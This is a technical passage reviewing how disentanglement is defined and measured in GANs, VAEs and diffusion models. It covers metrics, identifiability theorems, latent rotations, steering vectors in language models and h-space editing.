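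The grid also shows that disentanglement does not require working vectors. If the grid is $N$ squares wide, $N$ steps to the right bring the object back to where it started. If each step added the vector $n$, then $Nn$ would have to be zero, and so would $n$. The trained VAE had nonzero step vectors only because it lost the connection between opposite edges. The same problem arises if a transformation swaps between wearing glasses and not wearing them, because two swaps restore the original face but adding the glasses vector twice does not.

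Three-dimensional rotation is harder still. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order, so the rotations do not split into independent subgroups. Adding two vectors gives the same result in either order, so a generator cannot have one exact vector for turning a head and another for tilting it. For small angles the order hardly matters, which may be why pose vectors work on portraits, where the back of the head rarely shows.

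Working vectors aren't sufficient for this definition either, because vectors for a few attributes again leave the rest of the space undivided.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Other researchers measure several properties separately. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, call a code modular if each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor occupies only one or a few coordinates, and explicit if a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the factors from it. Eastwood and Williams call nearly the same properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and their scores are usually called DCI.

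To score modularity, Ridgeway and Mozer estimate the mutual information $m_{if}$ between coordinate $i$ and factor $f$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If $f^*$ is the factor about which the coordinate reveals most, and there are $N$ factors, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{f \neq f^*} m_{if}^2}{(N-1)\, m_{if^*}^2}$$

The first score is 1 for a coordinate that is informative about a single factor and 0 for one that is equally informative about all of them. The explicitness score is computed by training a logistic regression on the whole code for each value of each factor and averaging the results. Neither score involves generating or editing a picture.

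The table applies the three properties to small example codes. "Explicit" here means that a flat boundary can separate high from low values of each factor, or one range of angles from the rest. The last row is the earlier example with $z_3$, written in terms of a third factor $r$.

| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit | Working vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s,\; g)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
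| $(s+g,\; s-g)$ | no | no | yes | yes |
| $(s^3,\; g^3)$ | yes | yes | yes | no, equal steps have unequal effects |
| $(\cos\theta,\; \sin\theta)$ | yes | no | yes | no |
| $(s-r^2,\; g-r^2,\; r)$ | no | no | no | yes, for $s$ and $g$ |

Working vectors are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the three properties. Explicitness is the closest to an exception, because it follows if the working vectors span the whole space.

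DCI scores show how far the measures can diverge from the success of an edit. For coordinate $i$, Eastwood and Williams convert its importance for predicting each of the $K$ factors into shares $P_{ij}$ that sum to one, and define

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

In the code $(s+g, s-g)$, with both factors equally spread, each factor has a share of one half in each coordinate, so $D_i = 0$. Completeness is also 0, although the arithmetic is perfect and a linear model can recover both factors without error.

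Ridgeway and Mozer argue that compactness should not be part of the definition, because $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ represents angles better than $\theta$ alone, which jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. Higgins and colleagues also allow a factor to have several dimensions. The scores also depend on which model predicts the factors from the code. In 2018, Eastwood and Williams measured disentanglement in a VAE trained on pictures of a teapot and got a score of 0.67 with linear regression and 0.86 with random forests.

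Such disagreements continue. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the metrics, mentions an earlier comparison in which one metric sometimes fell as the others rose. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) warns that metrics based on trained regressors may not match what people see when they vary one coordinate at a time. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) rejects DCI and similar metrics for large embeddings because these metrics assume that factors line up with single coordinates. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) still uses DCI for diffusion models, so it tests disentanglement in the coordinate sense.

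### Path length and separability in StyleGAN

When Karras and colleagues presented StyleGAN in 2018, the existing metrics required an encoder, which their baseline GAN lacked, so they introduced two measures that need only a generator.

Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the picture changes along a path between two codes. To compute it, one draws two random codes, picks a random point on the path between them, and generates one picture there and another 0.0001 of the path further on. A neural network trained to match human judgements measures how different the two pictures are. The path length is this difference divided by the square of the step size, averaged over 100,000 such pairs. The paths are arcs in Z and straight lines in W.

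Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary in latent space separates images with an attribute from images without it. For each of the 40 CelebA attributes, Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier and discarded the half it was least confident about. They then fitted a linear SVM to the remaining latent codes and calculated how much uncertainty about the label remains, given which side of the boundary a code is on. The score is the exponential of the sum of these 40 uncertainties, so it would be 1 if every boundary fit perfectly.

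The table compares StyleGAN with a traditional generator, which takes in the code at its first layer. FID measures image quality, and lower values are better in every column.

| Generator | Space | FID | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
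| StyleGAN, 8-layer mapping network | W | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator improved its images but made separability in Z far worse. Once a mapping network can rearrange the codes, nothing in training keeps Z orderly, so a generator can produce good images from a poorly ordered input space. The two middle rows describe the same model, and each of its images has a code in both spaces. Order is therefore a property of a particular space, not of the generator as a whole.

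The jump from 10.78 to 170.29 looks larger than it is, because of the exponential. The total remaining uncertainty slightly more than doubled.

Image quality and disentanglement can improve together or move in opposite directions. Giving StyleGAN a deeper mapping network generally improved both. During training, however, FID kept improving while path lengths slowly rose, and Karras and colleagues concluded that improving the images had made the representation more entangled.

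Neither measure can test whether each factor has its own coordinate. Replacing the coordinates of W with any invertible linear mixture of them would keep straight lines straight and flat boundaries flat, so path length and separability would not change. Separability is a form of explicitness, and it does not penalise two attributes whose boundaries nearly coincide. Path length does not involve attributes, and a generator that always produced the same face would have a perfect score of zero.

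*What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the autoencoders that supply latent spaces for diffusion models. It measures the perceptual change in the decoded picture when a code is moved a small distance in a random direction. This also tests smoothness, which is not enough for disentanglement under any of the definitions above.

### Single channels in StyleSpace

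StyleGAN2 has another space, where single coordinates do control attributes. Each layer of the generator applies its own linear map to $w$ and adds a constant, which gives one number for each of the layer's channels, or feature maps. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) treats all 9,088 of these numbers as one space, called StyleSpace or S.

"StyleSpace Analysis" computed disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) scores for a face model. Since nobody knows the true factors behind photographs of faces, it used classifiers for 31 attributes and kept only the pictures with the top and bottom 2 percent of classifier scores. Informativeness here is prediction accuracy, so higher is better for all three scores.

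| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

S contains no information that W lacks, because the generator computes S from $w$ by applying linear maps and adding constants. Disentanglement still rises from 0.54 in W to 0.75 in S, only because the coordinates are different.

S's completeness score is slightly inflated by its larger number of coordinates, because the formula takes logarithms to the base of that number. For an attribute spread evenly over $m$ of $D$ coordinates, completeness is $1 - \log m / \log D$. A score of 0.57 in W therefore corresponds to about 15 coordinates per attribute, and 0.87 in S to about 3, so most of the improvement comes from attributes being spread over fewer coordinates.

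Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels respond to each channel and compared them with regions such as hair and mouth. In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on features rather than directly on colour (31 percent) consistently affected one region. Separate channels controlled the visibility of the ears, their shape and the presence of an earring. The share of channels that consistently affected one region was 15 percent in a model of cars and 8 percent in one of bedrooms.

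They then searched for channels that control 26 named attributes. For each attribute, they took 1,000 pictures that clearly showed it, ranked the channels by how consistently their values in those pictures differed from the average, and checked the top 30 by eye. They found at least one controlling channel for 16 attributes, and exactly one each for gender, black hair and grey hair. They found none for the other 10, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones".

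By the coordinate definition, S is partly disentangled, with a score of 0.75. Later accounts sometimes leave out "partly". For example, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each dimension of StyleGAN2's latent space can capture at most one attribute, which would require a disentanglement score of 1.

Attribute Dependency, another measure from Wu and colleagues, captures how much an edit changes attributes other than its target. They adjust the step size so that each method changes the target attribute's score equally, then average the changes in all the other attributes. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, editing single channels had smaller side effects than moving along GANSpace or InterFaceGAN directions at every edit strength. The result shows only how little these three edits affect other attributes, and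 a space whose factors lie along diagonals, which combine several channels, could score equally well.

### Building coordinates out of directions

Directions found in an entangled latent space can still be used to build a disentangled representation. In *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary StyleGAN2 models, with no term in the loss that rewards disentanglement. They searched W for ten directions at right angles to each other and made them the columns of a matrix $N$. The product $wN$ is a new code of ten numbers, each measuring how far $w$ extends along one direction. They then trained an encoder on 500,000 generated pictures to predict these ten numbers, so that it could also encode real images.

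This procedure would recover $s$ and $g$, up to scale, from the code $(s+g, s-g)$ if the search found the two diagonals. That is possible only because the diagonals are perpendicular. If the vectors for two factors form an acute angle, as those for glasses and male sex do in Progressive GAN, no orthogonal matrix can contain both.

They tested the codes on artificial datasets with known factors, such as the shape, size and colour of an object. One of their metrics was the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about that factor and divides the difference between the two amounts by the total information in the factor. An average of 1 would mean that, for every factor, one coordinate carries all the information and no other coordinate carries any. The table shows the average MIG for directions from four methods.

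| Source of directions | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Jacobian of deeper layers | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Voynov and Babenko's method | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

On Isaac3D, the SeFa code did slightly better than InfoStyleGAN, a StyleGAN trained with an extra term for disentanglement. InfoStyleGAN scored 0.328 in a large version and 0.404 in a small one. On the other datasets, the scores were comparable with those of VAEs designed for disentanglement. A network that solved visual puzzles from the codes mostly exceeded 95 percent accuracy when the codes used SeFa directions.

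Khrulkov and colleagues' scores show that ordinary StyleGAN training produced directions from which one can build a code about as disentangled as those of the specialised models of the time, though all of these scored far below 1. This is weaker than their suggestion that StyleGAN's latent space is already highly disentangled. The metric may explain part of the shortfall, because MIG is zero for a factor stored as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and several of the datasets include viewing angles. The result also covers only ten selected coordinates out of 512, in models trained on artificial images that cover nearly every combination of factors.

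### What newer studies measure

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still use "disentanglement" for different properties. *Boosting Latent Diffusion Models via Disentangled Representation Alignment* (2026) measures what it calls semantic disentanglement by training linear probes to predict attributes from a VAE's codes. These probes test only explicitness, so the code $(s+g, s-g)$ would get a perfect score. Across the four VAEs compared, the probe's score on CelebA rose from 0.62 to 0.66, while the FID of diffusion models trained on their codes improved from 17.4 to 7.6.

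That agreement with image quality disappears under a metric closer to the coordinate sense of disentanglement. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) uses the total AUROC difference (TAD), which measures how well latent variables uniquely capture yes-or-no attributes. On CelebA, InfoVAE had a better FID than β-VAE, a model designed for disentanglement (77.8 against 99.8), but a worse TAD (0.000 against 0.088). A diffusion autoencoder did better than both on each metric, with an FID of 22.7 and a TAD of 0.155. Whether better images come with better disentanglement therefore depends partly on which property one measures, though both comparisons cover only a few models.

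Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, give each factor a whole vector instead of a coordinate. Their autoencoder's code is a sum

$$z = s_1 \otimes v_1 + \dots + s_m \otimes v_m$$

in which $s_i$ is a fixed random vector that marks a slot, such as the type of a chair, $v_i$ is a learned vector for its value, such as "sofa", and $\otimes$ is an operation that combines the two and that one can approximately undo. The model had the best overall result on five of six scores for modularity, compactness, explicitness and DCI across four datasets, with relative gains of roughly 5 to 10 percent on the main ones.

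Once one separates the slots, this model meets the requirement that each factor have its own part, but the entries of $z$ itself mix all the factors. One can still edit by adding and subtracting, for example turning a sofa into a stool by subtracting the slot's old term and adding the new one. The vector for this change depends on the old value, so no single "stool" vector works for every chair.

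*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) used probes to compare how attributes overlap at different stages of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Attributes generally became more entangled between the text prompt and the image latent, the compressed picture that the model produces before decoding. This comparison tests whether the directions that read out different attributes are separate, not whether each attribute has its own coordinate.

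Even in StyleGAN2's W+ space, where every layer has its own vector, an edit can change far more of the code than its target requires. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) examined a text-guided editor that works in this space. When prompted to add bangs to a man's face, the editor changed the layers for hair, but also those associated with gender and facial structure and those for make-up, and the man's identity visibly shifted. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which bangs appear mostly on women.

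## Identifiability and equivalent latent spaces

Two generators can produce exactly the same pictures from different codes, such as $(s, g)$ and $(s+g,\; s-g)$, where $s$ stands for smile and $g$ for glasses. Pictures alone may therefore not determine which code a model learns. Statisticians call a representation identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to harmless changes, such as reordering its entries. Latent spaces are usually not identifiable, and latent arithmetic works in only some of the spaces that fit the data equally well.

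### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved how many alternatives there are. Suppose that an image depends on two or more independent factors of variation, so that their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

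$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

at almost every point. Changing any single factor therefore changes every entry of $f(z)$, which makes the new code completely entangled.

Suppose $G$ is the original generator and $f$ is an invertible map that mixes the coordinates of $z$ but preserves the prior. Then a second generator, $\tilde G(z') = G(f^{-1}(z'))$, produces the same images with the same probabilities when its codes are drawn from that prior. A representation that separates the factors in $z$ mixes those in $f(z)$, and no number of images is enough to determine which set of factors is right.

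The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by the probability of a value at or below it. The result is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution to each entry, which makes the code a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the code with an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the length of the code, so the rotated code has the same distribution.
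4. Undo the second step and then the first.

Only the rotation mixes the entries, and it mixes all of them because $A$ has no zeros. There are infinitely many such matrices, and each has its own $f$.

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers only priors with independent factors, although they expected a similar result for others. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that no fixed prior is enough for identifiability when the images are independent samples. More importantly, the theorem concerns arbitrary generators and datasets, whereas real images have structure, and a network may prefer solutions that match it. The theorem implies that a method needs such preferences, or inductive biases, and that they must suit the data.

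In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe training more than 12,000 VAEs, using six methods on seven datasets, to test how well the biases of existing methods worked. The choice of training objective explained only 37 percent of the variance between models. Settings and random seeds mattered more, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good runs without labels.

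### A rotation that leaves arithmetic intact

Two small examples show what such alternatives do to arithmetic. Let $s$ and $g$ be independent standard Gaussian scores for smiling and glasses, and let the original code be $(s, g)$. Rotating every code by 45 degrees gives

$$z' = \left(\frac{s-g}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{s+g}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The rotated codes follow the same prior, and a generator that first rotates them back produces the same images. But no coordinate corresponds to a single attribute any more. Raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the smile score by 0.71 and lowers the glasses score by 0.71.

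Arithmetic works exactly as before, because a rotation $R$ is linear:

$$R(z + \alpha n) = Rz + \alpha Rn, \qquad R(A - B + C) = RA - RB + RC$$

Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees turns the smile vector $(1, 0)$ into $(0.71, 0.71)$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) identifies this rotational ambiguity as the important exception in linear models, where non-Gaussian factors are identifiable but Gaussian ones are not.

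A rotated generator is no more complicated than the original. If the first layer computes $Az + b$, rotating the latent space by $R$ only requires replacing the weights $A$ with $AR^{-1}$, so training a GAN with a Gaussian prior does little to favour either version. For VAEs, *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that rotating the latent space does not change the training objective of β-VAE. In practice the symmetry is less complete, because the usual encoder adds independent noise to each entry, and rotating that noise generally makes it correlated. This can favour some axes over others.

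StyleGAN's W has even more equivalent versions, because no fixed prior constrains it. Any invertible linear map of W, including one that stretches or shears it, gives the same images if the next layers compensate. Such a map can change the angles between directions, so the right angle between the age and glasses directions in W is a property of the particular W that training produced.

### A rotation that breaks it

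If the angle of rotation grows with the code's distance $r$ from the origin, at 90 degrees per unit, the latent space twists into a swirl. Codes at any distance are spread evenly around a circle, and rotating the circle keeps them evenly spread, so the swirled codes still follow the Gaussian prior. The swirl does not change $r$, so a generator can use $r$ to undo the rotation and produce the same images as before.

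The table gives the codes of four faces in each space. The last row is "smiling minus neutral plus glasses", which should equal the code of the smiling face with glasses in the row above.

| Face | Original | Rotated by 45° | Swirled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Smiling | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Glasses | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
| Smiling with glasses | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1.40, 0.19) |
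| Result of the sum | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |

In the swirled space, the sum gives a face with a smile score of 1.40 and a glasses score of 0.19, so adding the smile has removed most of the glasses. No other vector would do better for all faces, because the step that adds a smile depends on where the face lies in the space. Subtracting the average code of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones would still return a vector, with a length of 0.92 instead of 1.6, so getting a vector is no evidence that the method works.

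Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, used a similar swirl, with an angle of $\sin(\pi r)$, to argue that straight lines and vector operations in a VAE's latent space are arbitrary. He attributes any good results they give to luck or to unspecified aspects of the model.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, show that the problem occurs in trained models. When they retrained a model on gene-activity data, the clusters of cells were similar, but the distances between them changed considerably. They also proved that lengths, angles and shortest paths are the same in all equivalent latent spaces if they are measured by the change in the generator's output. The proof assumes, among other things, a smooth generator that never gives two codes the same output. Straight-line distances between codes are not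 guaranteed to be the same unless the generator has zero curvature.

### What working arithmetic rules out

Let $T(s, g)$ be the code of a face with scores $s$ and $g$ in some equivalent latent space. Suppose that this space has a vector $m_s$ that raises only the smile score and a vector $m_g$ that raises only the glasses score, and that both work by the same amount from every starting code. Then $T(s + \alpha, g) = T(s, g) + \alpha m_s$, and likewise for $g$. Starting from the neutral face and adding first the smile and then the glasses gives

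$$T(s, g) = T(0, 0) + s\, m_s + g\, m_g$$

So $T$ must be a linear map plus a constant. If the codes must also follow the Gaussian prior, the constant is zero and the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so $T$ can only be a rotation or a reflection. Working arithmetic therefore rules out the swirl but not the 45-degree rotation, so it cannot show that the model has a separate coordinate for smiling.

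Vectors for a few attributes are again not enough to rule out a swirl, because the rest of a 512-dimensional space could still contain one. A swirl can also be local. In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) describe a swirl, for a uniform prior, that rotates only the codes inside a small ball, by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's edge. Testing an edit on a few faces could easily miss it.

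Arithmetic works in real models, which suggests that training tends to avoid strong swirls, although nothing in the distribution of the images requires this. The architecture is a likely reason. A network can absorb a rotation into the weights of its first layer, but to undo a swirl it would have to compute the length of each code and rotate the code by a matching angle. If the architecture is the reason, the success of arithmetic is partly evidence about which functions networks learn easily.

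### Directions that barely change the image

Even within a single latent space, different vectors can produce the same edit. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast the image changes along every latent direction in several GANs, using the matrix $H = J^{\top}J$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of perceptual features of the image with respect to the code. For a unit vector $v$, $v^{\top}Hv = \lVert Jv \rVert^2$ measures how sensitive the image is to a small step along $v$.

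In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, 57 of the 512 dimensions accounted for 99 percent of the total sensitivity. In a StyleGAN face model, 12 dimensions in Z and 124 in W accounted for the same share. Because the sensitive directions hardly differ from point to point, the insensitive ones form roughly the same subspace everywhere.

Wang and Ponce then showed edits from four GANs to 185 people. For the ten least sensitive directions, 48.5 percent reported any change, compared with 93.5 percent for the ten most sensitive, even though the steps along the most sensitive directions were 5 to 10 times shorter.

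If a step $v$ barely changes any image, then adding it to a working vector $u$ barely changes the edit:

$$G(z + u + v) \approx G(z + u)$$

Every attribute direction therefore belongs to a large family of vectors that make nearly the same edit. If $u$ has length 1 and a perpendicular vector $v$ has length 3 but barely changes the image, their sum points about 72 degrees away from $u$, so the angle between two directions may be a poor measure of how similar their edits are, as Wang and Ponce warn. They suggest that the purest member of a family is the shortest vector that makes the edit. When they removed a large component from direction vectors that earlier methods had found, the vectors still changed the same attributes.

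This may also help explain the smiling man of 2015, whose smile vector was probably mostly random. In a DCGAN trained on pictures of clothing, Wang and Ponce found that 17 of 120 dimensions accounted for 99 percent of the sensitivity. If the face model was similar, the random part of the smile vector, 8 units long in total, was only about 3 units long in the dimensions that mattered, which is still more than the real difference of 1.6.

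### Steering vectors in language models

In language models, the close counterpart to an attribute direction is a steering vector, which is added to the model's internal activations to make its text more polite, for example. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such a vector cannot be uniquely determined from the model's behaviour. For small steps, the model's output scores change by $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the activations. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect.

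The experiment used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. The original vector for each trait was a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, and the altered vector added a random vector of length one at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the trait in the texts produced with each vector. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

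Vectors computed by difference of means and by PCA also gave similar trait scores, even though some of them pointed in nearly opposite directions. This result is harder to interpret because vectors with a weak effect would also give similar scores.

The experiments support a weaker claim than the mathematics. Adding a vector with $Jv_0 = 0$ would leave the output scores unchanged, but adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the scores 54 to 105 percent as much as steering did. So the altered vectors changed the text in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the number of ineffective directions from activations on 200 prompts, which can vary in at most 199 dimensions regardless of how many directions affect the output. They acknowledge that they did not check this estimate against the Jacobian.

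Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering still works and call the limitation "representational, not functional". The same distinction applies to image models. Someone editing an image needs only one vector from the family, but someone who claims that a particular vector is the model's representation of smiling has to rule out the others.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Additional information or restrictions can exclude the alternatives. Non-Gaussian factors are enough to do this for linear generators, but not for nonlinear ones. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that a nonlinear generator can first turn each factor into a Gaussian one, which makes the rotation possible again.

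Labels help if they divide the images into groups in which the factors vary differently. Suppose the smile score has a variance of 4 in one group and the glasses score has a variance of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the two entries have a covariance of $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$ in that group. If we assume the entries are independent within every group, we can rule out the rotation. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews theorems that extend the idea to nonlinear generators. In a simple version, the groups must outnumber the factors and differ enough from each other. The order of images in a video can be used instead of labels.

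These theorems typically recover each factor only up to its own nonlinear rescaling. They therefore allow the code $(s^3, g^3)$, in which equal steps in the code produce unequal changes in the factors. Arithmetic rules this code out because it requires a code that is linear in the factors. A code that meets this requirement and also satisfies the theorems can differ from $(s, g)$ only in the order, scale and zero point of its entries.

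Labels added after training do not have this effect. A researcher can use them to find a smile direction equally well in the original space and in the rotated one, so finding the direction does not show which space the model has.

Paired images could rule out the rotation more directly. If two photographs differ only in glasses, their unrotated codes should differ in one entry, but their rotated codes differ in two. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention a second view of the same data as a substitute for labels.

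Interventions, which change the distribution of one factor but not the others, provide similar information, but they have to cover enough of the factors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance can still be rotated into each other without an intervention on either.

Other assumptions restrict the generator. One is sparsity, which means that each factor affects only part of the image. If smiling changes the mouth and glasses change the eyes, each rotated coordinate changes both regions, so the original code is sparser. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* uses such sparsity to remove the rotation ambiguity, even for linear generators with Gaussian factors. Buchholz and colleagues instead require the generator to preserve angles locally. With three or more factors, this fixes the code up to shifts, a common scale, and the order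 and signs of the entries. But their theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor, so it does not cover the usual Gaussian prior.

An additive decoder is a generator that sums separate pictures, each made from its own part of the code, as in $G(s, g) = P(s) + Q(g)$. With $a$ and $b$ as the two coordinates after a 45-degree rotation, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial a\, \partial b} = \frac{P''(s) - Q''(g)}{2}$$

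The rotated generator is also additive only if this is zero everywhere, which requires $P''$ and $Q''$ to be the same constant, as they are when both pictures change linearly. Otherwise, requiring additivity rules out the rotation. Faces fit the additivity assumption imperfectly, since glasses cover part of the face instead of being added to it.

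## Directions inside diffusion models

A GAN or VAE turns one latent code into a picture in a single pass, so it is clear where the arithmetic has to happen. A diffusion model needs many passes. Its training data are photographs mixed with Gaussian noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; n$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $n$ the noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 at step 0 to about 0 at the last step, $T$, which is often 1,000. A network learns to estimate the noise in $x_t$. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise $x_T$, removes a little of the estimated noise, and repeats this with the slightly cleaner result until step 0. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, observed that the layout tends to appear early and the details late. The network computes new activations at every step, and each step depends on the one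 before, so no single vector inside the network has the role of a GAN's latent code.

### Where the code could be

The starting noise, $x_T$, is the most obvious candidate for a latent space. Under a deterministic sampling rule called DDIM, $x_T$ and the prompt, if the model takes one, determine the whole image. Running the steps backwards recovers $x_T$ from a photograph almost exactly, so inversion is much easier than for a GAN.

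Directions in the starting noise are less useful. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, computed smile directions as average differences between examples with and without a smile. They needed only a few examples when they used the network's activations, but more than 200 for a similar result when they used the starting noise. The earlier estimate of random error explains why. Noise for a 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 entries, so with 200 examples per group the random part of the difference has a length of about 44. The real part would be only about 5, even if the two groups came from the highest and lowest 2 percent of scores.

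Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, found that small changes to the noise of text-to-image models gave similar pictures at first and then suddenly a completely different one. Directions that work for a single picture are easier to find. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, edited images by moving the noisy image $x_t$ at particular steps along directions computed for that image.

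Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, offer a second candidate, the compressed image that they denoise and a VAE decoder then enlarges. This image determines the output, because the decoder receives nothing else. But it is still laid out like a picture, for instance as a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each. Schaerf compares decoding it to unpacking a JPEG and finds the space neither smooth nor organised by visual similarity. Subtracting two such grids has much the same problem as subtracting photographs.

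The third candidate is the network's activations. Most of the models in this section use a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse grid with many channels and then enlarges it. The activations at the narrowest layer form h-space. In Haas and colleagues' face model, h-space has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step. Over 1,000 steps, that is 33 million numbers, about 170 times as many as in the finished picture, so h-space as a whole is not a compressed code.

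The h-space activations determine only part of the image, because a U-Net also has skip connections, which carry information from the shrinking half to the enlarging half without passing through the narrowest layer. Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped their h-space activations at every step, while keeping each face's starting noise and the random noise added later. Gender and other high-level features switched between the images, but the backgrounds did not.

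| Candidate | Fixes the whole image? | Do directions carry meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Yes, with deterministic sampling and a fixed prompt | To some extent, but they take many examples to find |
| Compressed image | Yes | Little, because it is laid out like a picture |
| h-space | No | Yes, for many attributes |

### Editing in h-space

The idea of editing in h-space comes from Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. Their method changes the usual denoising step, which has two parts. With $\epsilon$ as the network's estimate of the noise, a DDIM step is

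$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

$P_t$ is the predicted clean image. $D_t$ points back towards the noise and restores the amount that the next step expects. Suppose an edit shifts the estimate by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both parts. The next image then changes by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)}{\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

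The two terms nearly cancel because $D_t$ adds back what the edit removes from the clean image as noise. For example, if $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.5025$, the first term contributes $-0.709\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the second $+0.705\,\Delta\epsilon$, which leaves only $-0.004\,\Delta\epsilon$. Kwon and colleagues therefore change only $P_t$. They add a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the h-space activations and compute $P_t$ from the resulting noise estimate, but compute $D_t$ from the unedited one.

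To edit a photograph, they proceed in four stages:

1. They run DDIM backwards to find the photograph's starting noise.
2. In the early denoising steps, they run the U-Net twice per step, with $\Delta h_t$ for $P_t$ and without it for $D_t$.
3. Once the predicted clean image closely resembles the original, they stop editing and denoise normally.
4. In the last steps, they add fresh random noise, which improves the image quality.

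*GeoNaviDiff* (2026), a method for carrying attribute controls into diffusion models, still builds on this schedule.

The asymmetry is helpful but not essential. Haas and colleagues added their vectors to both parts and still got the intended edits. These edits were weaker, but they needed only one U-Net pass per step instead of two. The two shifts nearly cancel within a single step, but the small remainders can add up over hundreds of steps if they point the same way. Kwon and colleagues saw almost no change when they shifted both parts, but they illustrated this with random perturbations, which may not accumulate like this.

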